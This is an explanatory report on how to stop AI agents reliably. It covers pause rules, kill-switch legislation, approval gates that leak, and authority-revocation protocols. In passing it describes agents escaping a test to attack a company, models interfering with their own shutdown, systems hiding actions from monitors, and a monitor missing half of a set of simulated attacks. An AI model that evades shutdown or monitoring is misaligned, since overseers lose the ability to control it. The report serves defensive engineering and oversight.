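A platform that can only stop all agents at once can't carry out a rule to stop one faulty sub-agent. The manager could get around this by giving each sub-agent its own payment credential and blocking only the faulty agent's. Axios describes a similar commercial product, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it.

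Missing records can also force a broader stop than anyone wanted. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished on 1 July, after training a filter to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited. Similarly, the manager can't suspend orders for just one project unless the harness has recorded each order's project.

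### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can rule out a false alarm is a pause for a human decision with a default. The company published the details on 18 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The procedure has four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators.
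2. The investigators examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system brings up a concern.
3. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

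The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But agents can do a great deal while people deliberate. If 700 agents, about as many as joined the Hugging Face intrusion, each act once every two seconds, then in 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) they take

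700 × 1,800 / 2 = 630,000 actions

If the alert also takes its full 30 minutes, the total is 1.26 million actions. The rate of one action every two seconds is an assumption. Most of the actions might be harmless, but a single one could steal a password.

A milder response during the review would reduce this exposure. Limiting each agent to one action a minute would reduce the 630,000 actions to 21,000. Cutting off network access would prevent most harm to outsiders while letting the agents continue any work that doesn't need it. OpenAI could also pause the agents first and investigate afterwards. If staff resolved each alarm within half an hour, ten false alarms a week would interrupt testing for at most five hours. Whether pausing first is acceptable depends on how often the alarms are false, and OpenAI's announcement includes no figure for this.

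OpenAI plans to reduce the delay by removing people from the most urgent decisions. In a letter of 2 September, it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown (The Next Web, 2026). Less severe problems would get milder responses.

Automatic shutdown acts faster but can't respond to a problem that the detector misses. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts to detect each one. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks on every attempt and caught only eight every time. Those 20 attacks would not have triggered an automatic shutdown linked to this monitor. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the monitor might do better on ordinary failures.

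OpenAI already uses a narrower automatic response for its customers' agents. Its monitoring system can stop a single conversation when an agent appears to have misinterpreted instructions about sensitive data or destructive changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* cautions that a flag shows only that the actions need review, and that the system may miss problems or flag legitimate work. Stopping one conversation is proportionate to such an uncertain signal. But the agent can keep acting during the review, so it could send an email before the conversation is stopped.

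Restarting can be more selective than stopping, as it was in OpenAI's recovery from the Hugging Face intrusion. The company first paused every run in its research clusters in which a leading model could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided case by case what other work could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra runs were still on hold until they met stricter security requirements. The finance manager could do the same on a smaller scale, allowing price searches again after a quick check but purchases only after comparing every recent order with the suppliers' records.

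### Six ways a stop can fail

A suitable response can still fail when someone tries to carry it out. Perez describes six scenarios in which this happens, some hypothetical and some based on documented events. The last column of the table adds a possible safeguard for each.

| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. | The trades are complete before the investor can react, and reversing them is slow and costly. | Hold large trades before they execute. |
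| An agent lets a connected oven overheat while only a child is at home. | The child has no account and no permission to stop it. | Fit a physical switch that anyone can use. |
| An agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. | Stopping the agent doesn't bring the plants back. | Keep a reserve supply and a plan for restarting the plants. |
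| A system gets around a safeguard on another model's dangerous capabilities and causes a catastrophe. | Evidence may be scarce, and the system may resist interruption. | Keep controls and records where the system can't reach them. |
| An assistant drifts beyond its task in small, reasonable steps. | No single step justifies a stop. | Compare the total change with a fixed baseline. |
| A pilot continues an unstable landing approach. | The pilot could abandon the landing, and the rules require it, but the pilot doesn't decide to. | Use warnings that are hard to ignore or a default that needs no decision. |

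In the desalination scenario, the plants are already down when somebody stops the agent, and their capacity takes several days to return. Stopping an agent can also cause an outage if a service depends on it. If the purchasing agent renews the project's rental, stopping it just before the renewal date could take the project's website offline. The shutdown condition should therefore name a person or a simpler program to take over the renewal.

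Even trained people often fail to decide. Perez cites a 2017 aviation study, which found that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable approaches. Bystanders may also fail to act. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than 20 minutes riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference, but regular drills would be an easy precaution for staff who may have to stop an agent.

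It also helps to separate asking for a stop from ordering one. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend shutting down a unit and let the operator in charge of that unit order the shutdown. Similarly, a company could let any employee or supplier request a short pause of the purchasing agent, but let only the finance manager and a deputy order a full stop. The harness should verify who is giving the order, since an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues deleted its own files when an impostor told it to.

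The order of the steps matters too. Because an abrupt stop is dangerous in a chemical plant, operators there shut down in a defined sequence and rely on several layers of protection, from responding to an alarm to automatic shutdown, relief valves and physical containment. Perez notes that a halted agent similarly leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, which a clean stop has to deal with one by one. For the purchasing agent, the harness could use this order:

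1. Block new orders and new sub-agents.
2. Cancel scheduled orders.
3. Record which payments are still in progress, and cancel them where possible.
4. Save the agents' records and hand over any urgent renewals.
5. End the agents' processes.

If the harness began with the last step, a scheduled order might still go through, and the manager might not find out until the supplier confirmed it. When an agent is doing serious damage, though, the harness should cut off its credentials immediately, even if the shutdown is untidy.

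Perez also examined what was missing in recorded incidents that could have been stopped but weren't. It was mostly the legal authority to intervene for harms involving information or money, and the technical means for physical harms and those involving agents. Two language models classified the incidents, and judging what could have stopped them is partly guesswork. If the pattern is right, giving somebody the authority to stop an agent often won't be enough, because the technical means to do so don't exist yet.

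### The AI Kill Switch Act

No AI-specific law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running AI system, according to Perez. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would create such a power. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the official record of the U.S. House of Representatives. Congress had not enacted it or any similar law by early October.

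The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such steps after any of four kinds of incident:

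- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A system conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Control is lost, meaning that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

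These triggers concern serious harm, resistance to oversight and loss of control, so they would miss most of the ways of exceeding authority in the purchasing agent's checklist. A $2,400 purchase, an order in the 25th hour or a fifth sub-agent would not meet any of them, even if the company and the model were large enough for the bill to apply.

The examples in the definition of lost control include some breaches of permissions, such as changing operational rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A broad reading might cover the purchasing agent editing the list of approved suppliers. Buying capacity for another project might also count as pursuing an unintended goal. But a federal order would be far too heavy a response to either, and the manager's own triggers would still have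 to prevent them.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, but it doesn't make clear whether this covers incidents that spread beyond the test. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began in a test, but the agents attacked a real company outside the test environment. The bill defines one kind of structured testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so one could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. A clearer text would exclude only effects that remain inside the test.

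Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred, and the order would have to be proportionate to it. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify its compliance. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

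The Office of Congressman Lieu describes the bill as establishing a graduated response framework, from slowing a system to shutting it down. But the bill only requires the Secretary to consider whether companies must be able to respond in this way. The listed measures include disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, which could prevent some of the harm a shutdown would cause. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

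Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, as The Next Web notes. This is much less targeted than stopping one agent, because it affects everyone in the EU who uses the model.

The American bill has no rule for when a system may restart. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which remains in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. But a company that repairs the fault on the third day is too late to request reconsideration, and the bill provides no other procedure for showing the Secretary that the system is safe to run again.

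## Confirming that everything has stopped

Even after a trigger fires correctly and the harness shuts down the purchasing agent, a supplier may still receive an order an hour later. The agent may have put the order in a queue that another program processes, or scheduled it for midnight. A sub-agent that the harness has no record of may hold a copy of the payment credential. A transaction may also be half finished. If the agent has reserved $1,900 of servers, for example, the supplier may charge for them automatically unless somebody cancels the reservation.

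The harness can also report that a command has stopped when it is still running. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which a user interrupted a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three attempts. An agent that read this report after a restart might repeat the command, and if the command was a purchase, the manager would pay twice.

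Confirmation that an agent has stopped shouldn't come from the agent itself, because some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures this tendency.

### Four requirements for a stop

Khan's tests showed that an action could go through while a parallel branch waited for approval. Khan judged six agent frameworks against four requirements. The frameworks were LangGraph for Python, LangGraph for JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI has no approval gate because it asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

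| Requirement | Example for the purchasing agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that needs approval takes effect between the pause and the decision. | No order goes out while the manager considers it. | All five frameworks with an approval gate failed. |
| A rejected action never takes effect. | The supplier never receives an order that the manager rejected. | The same five failed, because the action could happen before the rejection. |
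| Each action takes effect at most once when work resumes. | The agent doesn't repeat an order that it placed before the pause. | Both versions of LangGraph failed, and three other frameworks passed. |
| Nothing takes effect after the harness reports a cancellation or timeout. | No order arrives after the manager sees "cancelled". | All six failed on cancellation in at least one configuration. Results for timeouts varied. |

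Khan generated 1,000 random workflows to find out when approvals fail in LangGraph, which runs parallel actions together in steps. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, but none of the 694 actions due in later steps did. The manager can't prevent this by answering faster, because the step finishes before the framework can receive an answer.

Effects that occurred after a cancellation mostly came from tools running in a separate thread, which the framework couldn't interrupt. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but the equivalent JavaScript tool didn't. Whether a cancel button works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote each tool.

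A timeout did not always stop the action. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, an action could finish after the caller had received a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had taken effect. LlamaIndex had no late effects, and OpenAI's framework did not allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt. These two results suggest that other frameworks could avoid the problem too.

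### How often actions escape an approval

Khan ran four models 300 times each in LangGraph to see how often real agents would cause these failures, which scripted tests can't show. The three tasks were ones that earlier tests had shown were likely to cause them. In 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%), an action took effect while the workflow was waiting for approval. The rate was 44% for GPT-4o, 19% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for DeepSeek's model.

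This happened when a model requested a consequential action together with a harmless one, such as a lookup. The consequential action took effect during the pause every time, which was almost inevitable because the test workflow put it on a branch parallel to the approval request. The 18% therefore mainly measures how often the models requested both kinds of action together on these tasks.

Khan also tested GPT-4o and Claude on more ordinary tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, and the results were reassuring. The models requested an action that would need approval in 71 turns, and they never requested a harmless lookup in the same turn. They usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

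However, GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions at once in nine of its 52 such turns. On tasks designed to need two separate actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. If the purchasing agent had to order servers and tell the project team about them, it might also request both at once, and the team could receive the announcement before the manager rejected the order.

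Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but no user in those reports described a parallel action taking effect during an approval. Khan is the paper's only author and designed the repair it recommends. GPT-4o was also about two years old by then, so independent tests with newer models would be useful.

### A gate outside the framework

The repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that checks every tool action before it takes effect. It holds an action until somebody approves it, and blocks it permanently if they reject it. It also blocks repeated actions and everything from a cancelled run. When Khan sent the actions from the 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause.

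SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes that agents made in 20 customer-service tasks, with a typical delay of about one millisecond. The sample is small, but it suggests that the gate causes few false stops when somebody approves the actions promptly.

The gate needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent tries again, so that it can recognise a repeat. If the purchasing agent gives each attempt a new order number, the gate will treat a repeated order as a new one. The harness could instead base the identifier on the requirement the order is meant to meet.

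The repair depends on complete mediation, which means that every tool must be connected to the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one, that tool can still act after a stop. Khan therefore used the operating system to block every network connection from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error that somebody is likely to notice. Tools that write to shared files or communicate with other programs on the same computer need further restrictions.

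If the gate goes down, the tools must not act, which would delay even legitimate purchases. The gate also cannot recall an order it has already released.

### When withdrawn authority can no longer act

A purchase may pass through a queue, a payment provider and a supplier, each run by a different company, so one gate may not cover the whole route. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) says such a system has stopped when no future protected effect can depend on the withdrawn grant, a state it calls root-scoped quiescence. The root is a source of authority, such as the finance manager's grant, and a protected effect is one that a registered service has to accept, such as an order or a payment.

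The procedure has five steps:

1. A central record marks the grant as withdrawn, so nobody can issue new permissions from it.
2. The system finds every task, credential and message that currently relies on the withdrawn grant.
3. Each service installs a fence, a rule that refuses any action relying on the withdrawn grant.
4. Each service accounts for the relevant actions it accepted before its fence, its unfinished tasks, and the messages it exchanged with other services.
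5. A verifier combines these accounts into a verdict.

Let a be the withdrawn grant and fₚ the moment when service p installs its fence. Every action k that p accepts must satisfy

a ∈ authority(k) ⇒ k comes before fₚ

where authority(k) is the set of grants on which p accepted the action. The order comes from p's own log, so the verifier doesn't have to compare clocks on different computers. Suppose the manager withdraws the grant at noon and a supplier installs its fence 40 seconds later. An order that the supplier accepted after 25 seconds still stands, but it must appear in the final account with a receipt.

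### A worker that serves two principals

Zhu and Wang use a counterexample, in which two grants support the same worker, to show why simpler checks fail. Suppose one ordering program serves both the finance manager and a marketing manager. The purchasing agent reserves $1,900 of servers and leaves a message in the program's queue asking it to confirm the reservation. The finance manager then withdraws the agent's authority. The harness receives acknowledgement of the cancellation, revokes the agent's access token and confirms that the agent's process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the ordering program can still read the message and confirm the purchase.

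| What the manager knows | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process has exited. | One program has ended. | A queued or scheduled task places an order. |
| A service has acknowledged the cancellation. | The service has received the request and may have acted on it. | The task finishes before the cancellation takes effect. |
| The issuer has revoked the agent's token. | Services that check this token will refuse it. | A credential derived from the token still works, or a supplier completes an order it has already accepted. |
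| Every service reports an empty queue. | Each queue was empty when the service checked it. | A message that was between two services arrives afterwards. |

The verifier rules out the last case by matching every message a service sent to a record showing that another service accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a missing message and a duplicate would cancel out.

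The ordering program, like the shared price-search agent described earlier, should keep running because it still has authority from the marketing manager. Zhu and Wang therefore record which grant each task relies on, so the finance manager's order stops while the marketing manager's orders continue.

A task can move from the withdrawn grant to another one only if the other grant is current and sufficient by itself. The system must make a new authorisation decision, and the task can't change or expand in the process.

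### Stopped, not stopped or cannot tell

The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the withdrawn authority has stopped: every listed service has a fence, and the accounts leave nothing open. "Not-Quiescent" means the verifier has found a specific problem, such as an unfinished task or an order that a supplier accepted after installing its fence. "Indeterminate" means the verifier cannot determine which applies because evidence is missing or contradictory.

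A specific problem takes priority over missing evidence, so if one supplier still has an open order and another hasn't answered, the verdict is "not stopped". Waiting longer never turns missing evidence into "stopped". Some suppliers may be unable to list open orders, block new ones, set a reliable expiry time or issue a final receipt. For them the verdict must remain "cannot tell", because the observations would be the same whether or not an order was still on its way.

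Zhu and Wang tested a local implementation on 17 cases:

| Situation | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A worker acknowledges cancellation, and there is no fence. | 2 | The service accepts the late action. |
| The central record withdraws the grant, but there is no fence. | 1 | The service accepts the late action, and the verdict is "not stopped". |
| The central record withdraws the grant, and the service installs a fence. | 2 | The service refuses the late action, and the verdict is "stopped". |
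| The system restarts, or a process tries to use outdated records. | 2 | The service refuses the late action, and the verdict is "stopped". |
| A task moves to another valid grant. | 1 | The task continues, and the verdict for the withdrawn grant is "stopped". |
| A service accepts two actions before installing its fence. | 1 | Both have receipts, and the verdict is "stopped". |
| A task is unfinished, or a message is in transit. | 2 | The verdict is "not stopped". |
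| A service provides too little evidence, or has no confirmed fence. | 2 | The verdict is "cannot tell". |
| Someone alters a request for a certificate, uses only part of the required authority, reports an unregistered message, or reopens a closed one. | 4 | The system rejects each attempt. |

The first three rows are the most informative. In each, the worker had scheduled the action before anyone intervened, which means the service refused it because of the fence.

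All 17 outcomes were as expected, but Zhu and Wang designed both the system and the cases. They used no real payment provider or supplier, and they didn't measure what happens after a process exits or an issuer revokes a token. Their argument against relying on those two events is formal, although the shared worker makes it easy to see why it is correct.

The guarantee also requires a complete list of services. If the purchasing agent has an account with a supplier that isn't on the list, the verifier could return "stopped" while that supplier is still processing an order. Even a correct verdict of "stopped" doesn't mean that every agent is idle or that anyone has reversed the earlier purchases.

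### Checking that a revocation reached every gateway

Fences work only if news of the withdrawal reaches them. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study systems in which gateways in front of the tools keep their own copies of agents' permissions. They divide a revocation into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation. |
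| C1 | The issuer's system has queued a message about it. |
| C2 | A receiving service has acknowledged the message. |
| C3 | The receiving service has verified and stored the message. |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the agent and has sent a receipt. |
| C5 | No action that the revocation should have blocked has taken effect during a set period. |

The revocation is complete when

C0 and, for every gateway g, C4(g) and C5(g)

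C1 to C3 are signs of progress, but they can't establish that the revocation worked. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases that are identical up to C3. In one, every gateway receives the update and refuses the agent. In the other, one gateway misses the update and lets an action through. Someone who checks only the first four stages can't distinguish the two cases.

The researchers created the second case on 16 cloud computers. Two receiving services each passed revocations to four gateways, and the researchers blocked the connection between one service and its gateways. That service still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but its gateways allowed 112 of 225 test calls, and each allowed call created a file or a database entry. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of computers. After the researchers restored the connection and the gateways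 received the revocation, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

The 112 calls are the ones the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways, so the result shows how much damage this fault can do, not how often it occurs.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a live agent that could respond to refusals. They revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further calls over 20 runs, and the gateways refused all of them. When the revocation was acknowledged and stored but never reached the gateways, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 of them changed a file or database. The agent completed only four of the 60 tasks in the whole experiment, so these numbers may not apply to more capable agents.

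In five of the 40 runs, the agent made no further calls after the revocation, so those runs can't show whether the gateways would have refused one. Similarly, an hour without orders is weak evidence that the purchasing agent can't place any, because it may just be idle. The manager can learn more by sending each supplier a test order with the revoked credential.

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that combines receipts from the gateways with independent records of what the calls changed. It classifies the revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. If an order goes through before a gateway sends its receipt, the verdict remains "violated" even after the receipt arrives.

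The researchers compared this monitor with simpler rules in eight cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Treating a stored message as completion gave seven false confirmations, relying on the gateways' receipts alone gave five, and the full monitor gave none. The cases came from the researchers' own tests, and the monitor covers only the gateways, calls and period specified in advance.

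### Stops that start other work

Stopping an agent can trigger a new action. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. The payment gateway described earlier blocks the agents when a signal is missing, but a backup program could respond to a missing signal by ordering servers. If the harness stopped the purchasing agent first, the backup program would no longer receive that agent's signal and would place an order.

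Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown to prevent this. The system keeps a protected record of everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved. A shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. Before stopping the agent, the controller must disable any task that would start when a signal is missing. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over first.

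The controller also has to deal with saved instructions and changed settings. Suppose the purchasing agent has written "reorder when capacity falls below 20%" in a file that another agent reads. Ending the purchasing agent won't remove the instruction, and the other agent may already have acted on it. The harness should disable the instruction and trace any work it has caused.

An independent verifier then checks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access. Neither the agents nor the shutdown software should be able to change the verifier's criteria or records. These checks shouldn't delay an urgent stop. Before a restart, people review the findings, the configuration and any saved information that the agents will reuse.

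Lu proposes this design for tests of advanced AI systems but doesn't report an experiment with it. Like the other designs, it depends on complete records.

### An acceptance test for the purchasing agent

The finance manager can test a stop by deliberately leaving work in each place where it might continue afterward. The test should use the real harness with test accounts at the suppliers, so that a failure costs nothing.

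| Set up before the stop | Pass if |
|---|---|
| An order is in the queue. | The queue drops it or the supplier refuses it. |
| The scheduler has an order due in ten minutes. | The scheduler no longer lists it, and no order arrives. |
| An order and an email, requested together, both need approval. | Neither goes out, and clicking "approve" after the stop does nothing. |
| A tool is 10 seconds into a 30-second purchase. | Nothing takes effect after the harness reports the stop. |
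| A sub-agent on another computer has a copy of the payment credential. | Every supplier refuses a test order that uses the copy. |
| A supplier hasn't confirmed a payment. | The final account lists the payment as unresolved. |
| A backup program will order servers if the agent's signal stops. | The harness disables the program before it ends the agent. |
| The ordering program has an order from another manager. | That order goes through. |

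Somebody other than the harness's developer should check the results against the suppliers' order records and mark each row pass, fail or cannot tell. The row for the unconfirmed payment can pass as a test of the harness's records, but the manager can't declare that everything has stopped until the supplier confirms what happened to the payment. The whole test passes only if every row does, so it can't pass if a supplier is unable to provide its order records.

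The observation period has to be longer than the longest delay in the system. If the queue retries failed messages every 15 minutes, watching for 10 minutes could miss an order. The manager should also repeat the test for each kind of stop, including a rejection, a cancellation, a timeout and a crash, because a framework may handle one correctly and mishandle another. The manager should test again after any change to the framework, the tools or the list of suppliers.

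Finally, the manager should restart the agent with the same task and check the suppliers' records again. If the agent bought $900 of capacity before the stop, it should buy only what the project still needs.
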